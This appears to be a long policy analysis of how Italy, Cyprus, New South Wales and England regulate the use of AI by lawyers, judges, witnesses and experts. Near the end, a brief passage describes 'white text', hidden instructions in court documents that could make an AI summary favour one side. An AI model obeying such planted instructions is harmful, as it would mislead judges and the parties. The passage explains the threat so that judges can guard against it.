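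The final amendment gave the CCBE part of what it wanted. It kept a reduced form of registration for exempted tools, but it weakened the duty on staff knowledge and postponed all the high-risk duties together. The CCBE does not appear to have published a position on the Commission's May draft, which would exempt some of the search tools the CCBE wanted regulated.

The National Bar Council of Attorneys-at-Law's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from one of the two branches of Poland's legal profession, stressed a predictable timetable and effective protection of fundamental rights. The fixed date provides the timetable. People whose cases come to court before December 2027 depend largely on their own country's law for that protection, and Italy had already passed a statute.

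## Italy's statute on AI in the professions and the courts

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 covers two matters that the AI Act leaves out or postpones. Lawyers must tell clients which AI systems they use and may use AI only to support their own work. Judges must make every decision on the law, the facts and the evidence themselves. The duty to tell clients is useful and easy to meet, but the limit on lawyers' use of AI is vague, and the articles on lawyers and judges contain no penalties.

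### What lawyers must do

Italy's AI law, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, appeared in the official gazette, the Gazzetta Ufficiale, on 25 September 2025 and took effect on 10 October. Article 13 covers all the "intellectual professions", including accountants and architects as well as lawyers. They may use AI only for instrumental and supporting tasks, and the intellectual work the client is paying for must prevail. The article does not use the word "human", but the limit makes sense only if the intellectual work is the professional's own.

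The article applies these duties to any AI system, regardless of risk. An Italian lawyer must give the client the same notice for a tool that proofreads letters as for one that predicts the outcome of a trial.

Since Article 13 has no penalty of its own, a client would have to rely on contract law or complain to the bar's disciplinary bodies. A second decree may make it easier to sue. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports that civil courts now presume a link between a breach and the damage in AI cases. It is unclear whether this presumption would cover a lawyer who breaches Article 13.

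### A contract review done mostly by AI

Suppose a company asks its lawyer to review a 60-page supply contract, which would take eight hours without AI. An AI tool reads the contract in five minutes, flags the risky clauses and drafts a memo. The lawyer spends 90 minutes checking the memo against the contract, corrects two points and sends it. Whether the lawyer's work prevails over the AI tool's depends on the measure used.

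| Measure | Lawyer | AI tool | Whose work prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 90 minutes | 5 minutes | The lawyer's |
| Words written | Two corrections | The rest of the memo | The AI's |
| Share of the original eight hours | 1.5 hours | 6.5 hours saved | The AI's |
| Judgment | Decides what matters to this client | Suggests what might matter | The lawyer's, if the check is thorough |

The most sensible measure of compliance is whether the lawyer exercised their own judgment. Italy's Civil Code already requires professionals to do the work personally, while letting them use assistants under their own direction and responsibility. By that standard, the lawyer complies by reading the contract, thinking about what the company needs and being able to defend every conclusion, and reading only the memo is not enough, even if the memo is perfect.

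The lawyer must still show that the AI did only supporting work. If the company hired the lawyer to negotiate the contract, the memo is preparation. If the company paid for the memo itself, the AI produced most of what the client bought, which is harder to call support. A cautious lawyer would read the contract first and then use the AI to look for missed points, but this would lose much of the time saved.

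The limit is harder to defend for large, repetitive jobs. Suppose a buyer wants to know which of 400 leases the tenants can end early. An AI tool extracts the answers, and a lawyer checks a random sample of 40 and finds no errors. The true error rate is then very probably below about 7%, or 28 leases. A buyer might accept that risk for a much lower fee. But the AI has done most of the work by almost any measure, and Article 13 makes no exception for clients who agree.

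The limit goes further than necessary, at least for business clients with their own advisers. Two arguments support it. Many clients cannot judge whether a sample of 40 is enough, and lawyers who only check AI output may lose the skill they need to check it. But a duty to explain the method and its error rate would be a less burdensome way to deal with the first problem, and the second is mainly about how firms train junior lawyers.

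### What to tell the client

Article 13 requires lawyers to tell clients about the AI systems they use in language that is "clear, simple and exhaustive". Its stated purpose is to protect the relationship of trust with the client. It does not require the client's consent, whereas the Florida Bar recommends obtaining consent for some tools. Nor does it require written notice or set a time for it, but the engagement letter is the obvious place.

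A standard clause saying the firm "may use AI tools" would probably not be enough, because the duty concerns the systems the lawyer actually uses. For the supply contract, a good notice would take four sentences to name the tool, explain that it produces the first draft of the memo, state whether the tool's supplier keeps the contract, and confirm that a named lawyer reads both the contract and the memo.

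It is difficult to write a notice that is both simple and exhaustive, since search engines and word processors now contain AI too. If the notice lists every tool, clients could miss the one that receives their documents. Lawyers could name that tool in the letter and list the rest in an annex, but clients may still not read or remember the notice.

### Higher fees for riskier tools

Law 132 also required the government to write further rules on professionals' use of AI, according to Finanza e Fisco. The result is Legislative Decree 179 of 2026, which also adapts Italian law to the AI Act. According to Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act*, the government published it on 8 October and it took effect on 23 October.

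Article 49 of the decree allows professionals' "fair compensation" to vary with the risk class of the AI system they use. Fair compensation is a legal minimum for professionals who work for banks, insurers, other large companies and public bodies. Ministers have twelve months to update the fee scales. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, l’impatto sui compensi professionali degli avvocati* (2026) notes that the article sets no percentages and grants no automatic increase. Only the government's explanatory report describes the change as a rise, on the grounds that riskier systems demand more skill, checking and responsibility.

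The Organismo Congressuale Forense (OCF), which represents the congress of Italian lawyers, wants the new fee scales to cover software licences, security, training and the time lawyers spend checking AI output. It warned that AI must not become an "alibi" for paying lawyers less. The request is partly reasonable because checking takes time. But the OCF's members would gain from higher fees, and clients have a fair claim to some of the benefit when AI saves time.

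The link to risk classes also suits lawyers poorly. The AI Act's rule for courts does not cover lawyers' tools, so a higher rate for high-risk systems would rarely apply to their ordinary work. Where it did apply, it would reward lawyers for choosing riskier tools. The OCF's proposal to pay for the checking itself makes more sense, as long as clients can see how long the checking took.

### How courts have punished misuse

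Italian courts have punished lawyers' misuse of AI, but no reported decision appears to rest on Article 13. NT+ Diritto's *Quattro sentenze fantasma e un conto da 30.000 euro* (2026) describes a case in which four invented rulings led to a bill of €30,000. That is far more than the lawyers in Ayinde had to pay, although the bill may include the opponent's ordinary legal costs.

In June 2026 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil and criminal cases, raised the sum payable for an appeal that contained AI hallucinations (NT+ Diritto's *Allucinazioni IA nel ricorso, si impenna la sanzione* (2026)). The money goes to a state fund for fines. Under the Code of Criminal Procedure, the person who brought a failed appeal normally pays that sum, so the client may have to pay first and then try to recover it from the lawyer. Zazoom's *L’avvocato che abusa dell’intelligenza artificiale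 rischia una sanzione aumentata* (2026), a news summary, instead describes the sum as a penalty for the lawyer.

In August a judge in Lecco, in northern Italy, objected to defence briefs that cited non-existent rulings. La Provincia Unica Tv's *L'intelligenza artificiale in tribunale* (2026) describes the mistake as potential gross negligence, which has long been a ground for making a losing party in a civil case pay damages. Studio Cataldi's *Ľutilizzo incontrollato dell'intelligenza artificiale al vaglio della Cassazione* also discusses the Court of Cassation's approach to uncritical use of AI in terms of aggravated fault. As in England, the courts are applying rules that predate AI.

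In early December, Greco of the National Bar Council (CNF) argued that documents drafted with AI are void (NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, Greco (Cnf): «Nulli gli atti redatti con l'IA»* (2026)). This is stricter than Article 13, which allows AI in a supporting role. Under Italian civil procedure, judges can generally treat a document as void for a formal defect only if a statute provides for it or the defect stops the document from serving its purpose, and an accurate brief serves its purpose even if it was drafted with AI.

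Voiding documents would also be disproportionate. Clients could miss a deadline and lose their cases because of how their lawyers worked, even if every citation was correct. Opponents would have a reason to accuse each other of using AI, and judges have no reliable way to settle them. Costs orders against lawyers who file false material avoid both problems.

### Decisions reserved to judges

Article 15 reserves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. In Italy "magistrate" includes public prosecutors, so the rule covers them, whereas the AI Act leaves unclear whether prosecutors count as judicial authorities.

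Article 15 assumes that courts use AI and lets the Ministry of Justice regulate tools that simplify judicial work, so it does not ban judges from using AI. A judge could ask an AI system for a draft and still comply, as long as the judge actually decided the case. However, a judge who approved the draft without scrutiny would appear equally compliant on paper.

Law 132 requires lawyers to tell clients about the AI they use, but does not expressly require judges to tell the parties. Article 14 requires public administrations to let the people affected know how their AI works and to keep its use traceable, while Article 15, on the courts, has no equivalent. The AI Act will partly fill this gap, but only when its high-risk duties start in December 2027.

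The Ministry of Justice must authorise any testing or use of AI in the ordinary courts until the AI Act is fully in force. The EU's delay in applying the Act probably extends the ministry's power, which raises a concern about judicial independence because a government department decides which tools judges may use, including in cases against the government. The ministry must consult the national agencies for digital services and cybersecurity, but Article 15 does not require it to consult the data protection authority, which supervises AI in the justice system under the new decree.

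The judiciary's governing council, the Consiglio Superiore della Magistratura (CSM), can discipline judges who rely on AI carelessly. Zazoom's *Sentenze scritte con l’aiuto dell’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), summarising a newspaper report from June, describes the CSM and the Court of Cassation as strict with judges who copy from AI without checking. Discipline helps enforce Article 15, but only when someone notices the copying.

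### Whether Italy may add to the AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state and prevails over conflicting national law. According to one of its recitals, it prevents member states from restricting the use of AI unless it expressly allows them to. It allows them to give workers stronger protection, but it contains no similar permission for lawyers' clients.

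Italy's best defence is that Article 13 regulates professions, which EU law leaves largely to member states, rather than AI products. A bar that forbids lawyers to delegate their judgment to a paralegal can presumably forbid them to delegate it to software. The defence works well for the duty to inform clients, which doesn't stop anyone from using a tool. It is weaker for the limit on lawyers' use of AI, because that restricts tools that the AI Act deliberately leaves almost unregulated.

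Article 15 is easier to defend under EU law, because the AI Act lets national law put further duties on organisations that use high-risk systems, and the Act's recital on court decisions supports the article's aim.

The European Commission gave a formal opinion on the Italian bill in November 2024, urging closer alignment with the AI Act. The final law uses the Act's definition of AI, and Article 3(5) states that the law creates no obligations beyond the Act's for AI systems and general-purpose models. The Sondrio bar association (Ordine degli Avvocati di Sondrio) makes the same point in *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull’intelligenza artificiale*.

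Read broadly, the assurance in Article 3(5) would leave Article 13 without effect, since the AI Act does not require lawyers to tell clients about their research tools. The two provisions are compatible only if Article 3(5) covers duties attached to AI systems and not those attached to a profession, such as the duty in Article 13. No court appears to have ruled on this. An Italian judge who found a real conflict would have to set Article 13 aside.

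### The guide for judges in Cyprus

Cyprus's two highest courts, the Supreme Constitutional Court and the Supreme Court, issued a guide on judges' use of AI on 19 October 2026. Sigmalive's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στα δικαστήρια* (2026) reports that the guide advises against using AI to decide cases, develop legal reasoning or evaluate evidence. The guide also describes AI tools as unsuitable for original research into law or facts, especially when judges cannot check the answers against official sources. Judges may use them to remind themselves of material they already know.

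The guidelines are binding, and breaking them may be a disciplinary offence, depending on the circumstances. A Cypriot judge is therefore safest treating the three "not recommended" uses as forbidden, although a disciplinary body might excuse a use that it would not excuse under a clear ban.

The Cypriot guide is stricter than Article 15 on legal reasoning. An Italian judge can accept reasoning proposed by an AI system after properly considering it, while a Cypriot judge should not ask for it. This avoids having to determine whether a judge reviewed a draft carefully or just signed it, but it means losing drafts that a careful judge could have used well. The guide also leaves the choice of limits to judges rather than a ministry.

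The guide is stricter on research than the European Commission's draft guidelines, which exempt some search tools. The guide's warning makes sense for a general chatbot, but less so for a search tool that links each answer to a judgment in an official database.

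## AI in witness statements and expert reports, in New South Wales and England

Italy and Cyprus regulate how lawyers and judges use AI, but witnesses use it too. New South Wales bans the use of generative AI to write or rewrite a witness's evidence. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council recommended a lighter rule in October 2026, under which witnesses would declare that AI had not shaped the substance of their statements. Both rules have a good aim, but a court will often be unable to tell whether a witness has complied.

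### Why evidence is the hard case

A witness of fact tells the court what they saw, heard or did. Under English rules, the statement should be in the witness's own words where practicable, because the judge has to work out what the witness remembers and how sure they are.

Suppose a pedestrian writes, "I think the van was doing about 40, but I only saw it for a second." She asks a chatbot to make this sound more professional and gets "The van was travelling at approximately 40 mph." A judge deciding whether the driver was speeding needs to know about her doubts, but no database search would reveal that they were removed. Cross-examination may not reveal them either, because witnesses reread their statements before trial and may come to believe them.

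Solicitors usually draft witness statements, and they were tidying up hesitant language long before chatbots did. Practice Direction 57AC, a set of rules for trial statements in the Business and Property Courts, is meant to prevent this rewording. It discourages leading questions, limits the statement to what the interview notes contain and requires the lawyer to sign a certificate of compliance. AI makes the rewording easier and lets witnesses do it at home, where nobody with professional duties sees the first version.

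### The ban in New South Wales

The Supreme Court of New South Wales' Practice Note SC Gen 23 took effect on 3 February 2025. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) adopts it for that court, and the Local Court of New South Wales' *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) did the same from January 2026, so the note now covers small claims as well as major trials. It binds both lawyers and people without a lawyer.

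Nobody may use generative AI to produce the content of an affidavit (a sworn written statement), a witness statement or a character reference, or to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. Each of these documents must state that generative AI did not produce its content. The pedestrian's edit would break the rules even if the chatbot had preserved the doubts she expressed, because the rules prohibit rephrasing.

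The note does not apply to software that only corrects spelling or grammar, transcribes, translates or formats. It also allows work that is "merely preparatory", an exception that the Supreme Court of New South Wales (2025) clarified shortly before the note took effect. A solicitor may therefore have AI build a chronology from a client's emails before interviewing the client. This leaves a gap, because a witness who reads the chronology first may repeat its version of events in the statement.

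In another respect, the ban looks too wide. It covers "other material tendered in evidence", which, taken literally, includes a business email that someone wrote with AI two years before the dispute began. The court probably did not mean to ban such material, since the note's disclosure duty does not apply to attachments that were not created for the case, but it could easily say so.

Chief Justice Andrew Bell defended the ban as a way to keep inaccuracies and "laziness" out of the profession (Neilson, 2024, *‘Not a substitute’: Chief Justice responds to criticisms of GenAI ban*). Lawyers who ignore it risk contempt of court and the loss of the material. Laziness is a poor reason for a rule that also binds witnesses. A better reason, also in the note, is that an affidavit should reflect a person's own knowledge. This also explains why the ban covers secure tools as well as public chatbots,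 since a secure tool can change someone's account just as easily.

The court's rules are much less strict for legal argument. Lawyers and unrepresented parties may draft submissions with AI if they verify in the document that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant. They may not rely solely on another AI tool for this check. Unlike Florida's rule, this duty applies only to people who used generative AI. The note counts a search engine's written answer as generative AI, so lawyers who rely on one without realising this could miss the duty.

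#### Experts and confidential documents

Experts need the court's permission, called leave, before they use generative AI to draft any part of a report. In the application, they must name the program and its version, explain the benefit of using it and list the documents they want to submit to it. An expert who gets leave must identify the parts of the report that drew on AI and normally attach a record of how they used it, including the prompts.

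The leave requirement suits an accountant who wants AI to sort 50,000 transactions, because the other side can object to the method before anyone pays for the work. It is burdensome for a surveyor who wants a shorter summary of findings already written, which also needs leave. The attached prompts will help an opponent understand the method, but rerunning them may not give the same answer, because generative AI can respond differently to identical requests.

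The note also restricts what anyone may type into a generative AI program. The restriction covers material under a suppression order, documents obtained by subpoena, and documents the other side had to hand over for use only in that case. The person running the case must first be satisfied that the material will stay within a controlled platform, that the supplier is bound to confidentiality, and that nobody will use the material for anything else or to train a model. A litigant who pastes an opponent's medical records into an ordinary chatbot would probably break this rule. This may be the best-justified part of the note, because the check takes little effort and a leak would harm someone who never agreed to the risk.

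#### The review

The Chief Justice promised periodic reviews and opened one after nine months, inviting lawyers to comment by 18 December 2025 (Bell, 2025, *Use of Generative AI*). No amended version appears to have followed, and *GenAI use in litigation* (UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession, 2026), a list of Australian court guidance, still marks the note as "currently under review". No one has published figures on how often experts ask for leave or how often judges find a breach, and both would help the review.

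### The Civil Justice Council's first proposals

In England, by contrast, a working group of the Civil Justice Council, chaired by the senior judge Sir Colin Birss, started by asking whether lawyers needed any new court rules at all. Two of its seven members came from the Law Society and the Bar Council. Its interim report of February 2026, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, went through court documents by type and set aside "administrative uses", such as spelling correction and transcription, which add no substantive content.

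The group proposed no AI declaration for statements of case (which set out a claim or defence) or skeleton arguments (the written summaries that lawyers give the judge before a hearing), as long as a named lawyer took professional responsibility for them. The alternative was a declaration like those some American courts require. The Northern District of Texas, for example, requires a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page.

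The group feared that declarations would raise more questions and cause delay, particularly as AI becomes part of ordinary legal software. I find a simpler objection more persuasive. A judge who reads that AI drafted a skeleton argument still has to check whether the cases it cites exist.

The group proposed stricter rules for trial witness statements, under which the lawyer would have to declare that AI had not generated the content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". These verbs closely follow those in the New South Wales note. The group proposed no declaration for statements used before trial, treating them like skeleton arguments.

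That distinction is hard to defend. Judges often decide urgent applications, such as a request to freeze someone's bank account, on written statements without hearing the witnesses. An embellished statement may get less scrutiny than it would at trial, where the witness has to answer questions about it.

The group thought experts could properly use AI to produce some of their evidence, as long as they explained that use. It proposed that they describe any non-administrative use and name the tools.

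It also asked about machine translation of witness statements. One option was to let parties use publicly available translation tools if they named the tool, since the other side could then check the translation against the original.

### What the responses said

The consultation largely supported the Bar Council's view that lawyers need no new court rules on using AI, at least for their own documents. In a mid-2026 update, the working group reported that existing professional duties were "sufficient" for pleadings and skeleton arguments, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*.

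Respondents disagreed about witness statements. Some worried that AI could reshape or embellish evidence in ways that were not immediately obvious. The group observed that many of these concerns predated AI, and asked whether statements of truth and cross-examination were enough to deal with them.

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), whose members mostly act for injured claimants, agreed that AI should do no more than correct a witness's grammar and spelling. But it opposed a compulsory declaration and preferred guidance, as Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements “would reduce efficiency”* reports. APIL expected a declaration to lead to "satellite litigation", meaning costly side disputes about procedure. It also pointed out that a witness may rely on documents that AI helped to write, such as a workplace accident report, and an opponent might then challenge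 the declaration.

APIL accepted disclosure of AI use by experts because lawyers cannot easily judge a report outside their own field. The same reasoning explains much of the pressure for stricter rules. Bond Solon, a company that trains expert witnesses, surveyed 525 experts in 2025 and found that 20% had used AI in that role. It suggested that it might be time for strong guidance from judges, including court rules. Training companies gain from new rules, and the experts who answered may not be typical. But even if only 5% of experts use AI, opposing parties have good reason to ask how they use it.

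The interim report also cites an American case, Kohls v Ellison, in which an expert used AI to draft a report and accidentally submitted false information. The judge excluded the expert's evidence. It may take another expert to catch a false reference to a scientific study, unlike an invented case.

### What changed in the final report

The final report, published at the end of October 2026, contains 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. The report keeps the position on lawyers' documents but rewrites the proposal on witnesses.

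| Question | Interim report, February 2026 | Final report, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of case and skeleton arguments | No AI declaration | No AI declaration |
| Who declares for a witness of fact | The lawyer | The witness |
| What the declaration covers | AI did not generate the content, which includes rephrasing it | AI did not generate or influence the substantive content |
| Which witness statements | Statements for trial, prepared with a lawyer | Statements by witnesses of fact |
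| Experts | Explain all but administrative uses and name the tools | Declare AI that generated or influenced the substance, in enough detail for others to test the evidence |
| Permission to use AI | Possible rule on applying to the court | No duty to apply |
| Litigants in person | Left out, with a possible later report | Urgent work on guidance |

The new test depends on what happened to the evidence, not on which tool the witness used. Legal Futures reports that the group wanted to focus on "the result of such use". The pedestrian could not sign the declaration, because the chatbot removed her doubts about the van's speed. A witness whose software changed "me and Dave went in" to "Dave and I went in" could sign it. Under the interim wording, that witness would have had to ask whether the change was a grammar correction, which was allowed, or rephrasing, which was not.

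The final version is more lenient on style, and even looser than the existing rule that a statement should be in the witness's own words. A witness could let AI rewrite every sentence without changing the meaning and still sign the declaration truthfully. The practice direction should repeat the own-words rule next to the declaration, or witnesses may assume the declaration is all they have to satisfy.

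The word "influence" makes the final version stricter in another way. A witness might ask a chatbot what usually causes a ladder to slip and describe a fall in those terms. The chatbot wrote none of the statement but may have influenced it. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers worry even routine preparation and research could count. The New South Wales rule is clearer because it exempts preparatory work, but it would miss the ladder case. "Influence" is the better word if the practice direction includes examples.

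A drawback of moving the declaration from the lawyer to the witness is that the witness may not know what software the solicitor used to draft the statement. The solicitor, in turn, may not know what the witness did at home. If both worked on the document, both should declare what they know. A solicitor who signs a false declaration also risks their career, while most witnesses have no professional licence to lose.

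The group asked the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the civil courts' rules, to put all this into a practice direction. The direction would also bring together lawyers' existing duties to verify AI output and the penalties for misuse. The professional regulators would consider joint guidance and training.

Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, notes that statements lawyers prepare and sign themselves need no new rule. Legal Futures adds an exception for lawyers who give evidence as witnesses of fact. This exception is sensible because a solicitor, like anyone else, can misremember a meeting.

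### Whether a declaration would catch misuse

A declaration that AI did not shape the evidence does not by itself enable a court to detect AI use. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* argues that neither people nor software can reliably identify AI use in a document, so a court may never know about it without an admission, an audit trail or an obvious sign. The author accepts that evidence should be the witness's own but worries about rules that nobody can apply fairly.

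The case that prompted the article supports part of that worry. In Godwin v Godwin, a High Court dispute in April 2026 over what should happen to a dead person's body, the defendant and his former wife disclosed "limited assistance" with grammar, spelling and presentation from a "digital assistant", which was ChatGPT. They said it had not added, removed or moved any words. The judge doubted that people normally call ChatGPT a digital assistant, thought the phrase might itself have come from the chatbot, and had no first drafts to compare. He treated both witnesses' evidence with caution.

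The judge could ask these questions only because the witnesses had mentioned the assistant. Someone who had used ChatGPT more heavily and kept quiet might have avoided them. Voluntary disclosure can therefore disadvantage honest witnesses. A compulsory declaration reduces that problem because every witness has to answer, so an honest answer no longer stands out. A witness could still lie, but a dishonest declaration could be contempt of court, whereas staying silent under a voluntary system would not carry that risk.

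AI use may also leave more evidence than the Doughty Street article suggests, because many chatbots save conversations. In R v FGD, a criminal appeal decided in June 2026, a complainant produced screenshots during cross-examination to answer a challenge about where they had been. The court ordered an examination of the phone, which found AI-generated practice questions with suggested answers. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* explains that the Court of Appeal treated this as witness coaching, which English law forbids whether a person or a program does it.

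FGD concerned preparation for questioning, so a declaration about a written statement might not have covered it. The case also shows how intrusive it can be to find out whether a witness used AI, because it can mean searching their phone. Few judges would order that in a dispute over a £3,000 repair bill. In most civil cases, the declaration will have to work by warning honest people who do not know that polishing a statement can change the evidence. Nobody has measured how many such people there are, but they seem likely to outnumber witnesses who set out to deceive.

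The rule would be easier to enforce if witnesses also had to keep their first written account, or the notes or recording of their interview, which would take little effort. The interim report recognised that an AI-assisted statement could mislead without such records, but it did not propose a general duty to keep them. Drafts prepared for litigation are usually privileged, so an opponent could not demand them. But a party whose witness was accused could choose to produce them, as the defendant in Godwin would have had good reason to do.

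#### Ordinary software

The New South Wales note and the interim report both exempt grammar correction and transcription. This keeps the burden low for most people, but neither use is always harmless. Grammar software often suggests deleting phrases like "I think" as wordy, and a witness who accepts the suggestion ends up stating a belief as fact. The final report's test is better here because it would apply to that change whatever the software was called.

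Transcription is also less safe than the exemption implies. Hilborne (2026) reports in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* that social workers' use of AI transcription tools is affecting the integrity of written documents, with "significant risks" for family justice. Many transcription products also summarise the conversation, and summaries leave things out. The exemption should cover only word-for-word transcripts that someone has checked against the recording.

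The Doughty Street article also discusses people with learning difficulties or little education, who may need help to give a clear account. The interim report treats accessibility software as administrative, which covers someone who dictates a statement but not someone who needs a chatbot to put scattered memories in order. A witness who used a chatbot that way could not truthfully sign the proposed declaration. Courts should let such witnesses disclose how they used the tool and attach the account they gave it, as experts would.

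The balance is easier for experts because their opinions rest on methods that others can test. Disclosure gives the opponent something to question, and requiring an application for leave in every case would add cost but little information. Judges need not wait for the new rules. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports such an instruction in early November, in line with the council's recommendation.

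### Why litigants in person were left out

The working group's original task concerned only lawyers. It was also reluctant to discourage litigants in person from using what may be their only source of help. The group suggested that a declaration might at least alert a judge to possible errors, but noted that people might ignore the requirement. It reached no conclusion.

This left a large gap. In Godwin, for instance, both sides represented themselves, but the judge could still object to the statements because a district judge had ordered the parties to follow Practice Direction 57AC, including its certificate. A court can therefore already hold unrepresented witnesses to a strict standard if it tells them beforehand.

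Respondents to the consultation asked for guidance anyway. The final report recommends that the Civil Justice Council and the rule committee consider it "as a matter of urgency". Sir Colin Birss, who will soon become Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, has separately suggested a strict page limit for litigants in person outlining their case, to help judges cope with long AI-written claims. A limit would save judges' time, but it would probably not reduce the use of AI, because chatbots can easily condense text. It might also hurt people who write their own claims and find it hard to be brief.

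The final report makes it easier to include litigants in person, because the witness now signs the declaration instead of a lawyer. The rule committee still has to decide whether the declaration applies to litigants in person who give evidence in their own cases, as most do. It should apply to them, with a plain explanation on the form and a chance to submit a corrected statement. Someone who learns from the form that a chatbot may have changed their story can fix the statement, and losing the evidence altogether would be out of proportion to an innocent mistake.

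### What applies now

In New South Wales, SC Gen 23 is binding while the review continues. England and Wales have no general rule requiring an AI declaration in civil cases, and the council's recommendations are not binding until the rule committee acts on them. The own-words rule still applies to witnesses, as does Practice Direction 57AC in the Business and Property Courts. The White Book, the standard commentary on civil procedure, says these rules generally appear to rule out using generative AI to draft witness statements. A careful solicitor should therefore already treat AI-written evidence as forbidden.

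Northern Ireland has moved faster. Its Lady Chief Justice, Dame Siobhan Keegan, has issued a practice direction for all civil cases that takes effect on 6 January 2027, according to Irish Legal News' *NI*. It covers litigants in person, witnesses and experts as well as lawyers. Anyone who relies on AI-assisted material must verify it independently, and checking it with another AI system is not enough. The direction does not require a routine declaration, but a judge may order someone to disclose whether and how they used AI. Judges can reject documents, exclude evidence or order costs if people do not comply.

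If witnesses must disclose AI use only when asked, the great majority have no extra paperwork. This works well when something in a document looks wrong, such as a citation to a case nobody can find. It works less well for evidence, because a judge needs a reason to ask, and a statement smoothly rewritten by AI rarely looks suspicious.

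## The English judiciary's rules for its own use of AI

Judges in England and Wales follow AI rules that the judiciary wrote for itself. The newest is a position statement of 9 October 2026 by Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, who became Master of the Rolls in November. It forbids AI to decide cases and limits judges to approved tools. The limits are sensible, but they are not law, no outside body enforces them, and judges generally do not have to tell the parties that they used AI.

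### What the position statement requires

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* sets out a "cautious but positive" approach. It mainly addresses the senior judges who choose and introduce AI tools, together with the Ministry of Justice and HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the government agency that runs the courts. Separate guidance covers how individual judges use the tools.

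According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. The ban applies to disputes of any size. The judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and remains fully accountable for it, according to Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026).

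The rules don't make clear whether a judge may ask AI for a first draft. If a judge reads the file, corrects two paragraphs of an AI draft and signs it, they have reviewed, verified and approved the output. But as under Italy's statute, nobody else can tell whether the judge's own reasoning came first. The judiciary could settle this by requiring judges to write down their decision and main reasons before they ask for a draft. Birss uses AI only after finishing a judgment, and hinted in May that having it write rulings from scratch would go too far (Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026)).

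Approved tools must keep their data in the UK, have business-grade data protection and have web access switched off. Judges have two secure systems, a version of Microsoft's Copilot and one that HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice developed, according to Birss's April speech *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026).

Switching off web access keeps case details out of search queries and newspaper accounts of the dispute out of the answers. But a tool that cannot look up judgments is more likely to invent them. A part-time judge quoted in Rozenberg's *Judging AI* found the secure Copilot "not very adept", and worse than commercial models at finding sources of law. Judges are more tempted to use a public tool when the approved one is weak.

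A steering group chaired by the lead AI judge must assess the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues raised by any new tool or use before it goes ahead. The group belongs to the judiciary but is at least separate from the companies that sell the tools. Under the EU's high-risk duties, by contrast, the provider of a court tool will be able to assess its own compliance.

### The guidance to individual judges

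The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared, and has revised it twice. The April 2025 version added a section on Copilot. The October 2025 version dropped that section and, according to Hogan Lovells' *Judicial AI guidance updated*, added warnings about confidentiality and hidden text. The guidance covers judges, tribunal members and magistrates, as well as their clerks, assistants and legal advisers.

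The October 2025 version treats AI as potentially useful for summarising long texts, preparing presentations and office work such as sorting emails or writing up meetings. It does not recommend AI for legal research or legal analysis. Judges may use a chatbot to remind themselves of law they would recognise as correct, but should check the result against an authoritative source. One reason for the caution is that what the models produce about the law is often based heavily on American and historic material. Judges in Cyprus later received similar advice in binding form.

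The judiciary advises against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That judgement describes the chatbots of 2025 and weakens as models improve. The position statement's ban on displacing a judge's reasoning has a firmer basis, because it applies however well the AI reasons.

The two documents also conflict over public chatbots. The guidance lets judges use them if they enter only information that is already public, and recommends turning off the chat history. The position statement allows only approved tools. A judge who asks ChatGPT for the time limit on contract claims therefore follows the guidance but seems to break the statement. The judiciary intended the two documents not to overlap, so it should revise the guidance to match the statement.

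Judges must read the underlying documents even if AI has summarised them. One reason is "white text", instructions written in white on a white background that software can read but a person cannot. A party could use it to make a summary favour their side, but a judge who had read the document would notice that the summary did not match it.

Judges may also ask litigants in person whether they used a chatbot and what checks they made. The guidance lists clues that text came from a chatbot, such as American spelling, unfamiliar cases and leftover prompts, but a user can remove most of these with one more instruction to the chatbot.

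### What the pilots tested

The pilots started with uses the judiciary considered lower-risk: summaries, transcription, redaction, plain-language writing, chronologies, document analysis and administrative work. Birss has also described using AI to check his finished judgments for inconsistencies. These uses carry different risks, partly because judges use some before deciding a case and others after.

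| Use | When the judge uses it | What an unnoticed error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a hearing | Before deciding | Change what a witness seems to have said, although a recording can settle it |
| Summarising the parties' papers | Before deciding | Hide an argument from the judge |
| Building a chronology | Before deciding | Leave out the event that matters most |
| Checking a finished judgment for inconsistencies | After deciding | Little, because the judge can ignore a bad suggestion |
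| Suggesting redactions | After deciding | Reveal who a child or a victim is |

Redaction cannot affect the result of a case, but a mistake could do lasting harm to someone the court meant to protect. AI seems to have made judges more careful here, as some told Birss that it had spotted combinations of details, beyond the obvious names, that could identify a person. Summaries and chronologies deserve more caution than the "lower-risk" label suggests, because they shape what the judge notices first.

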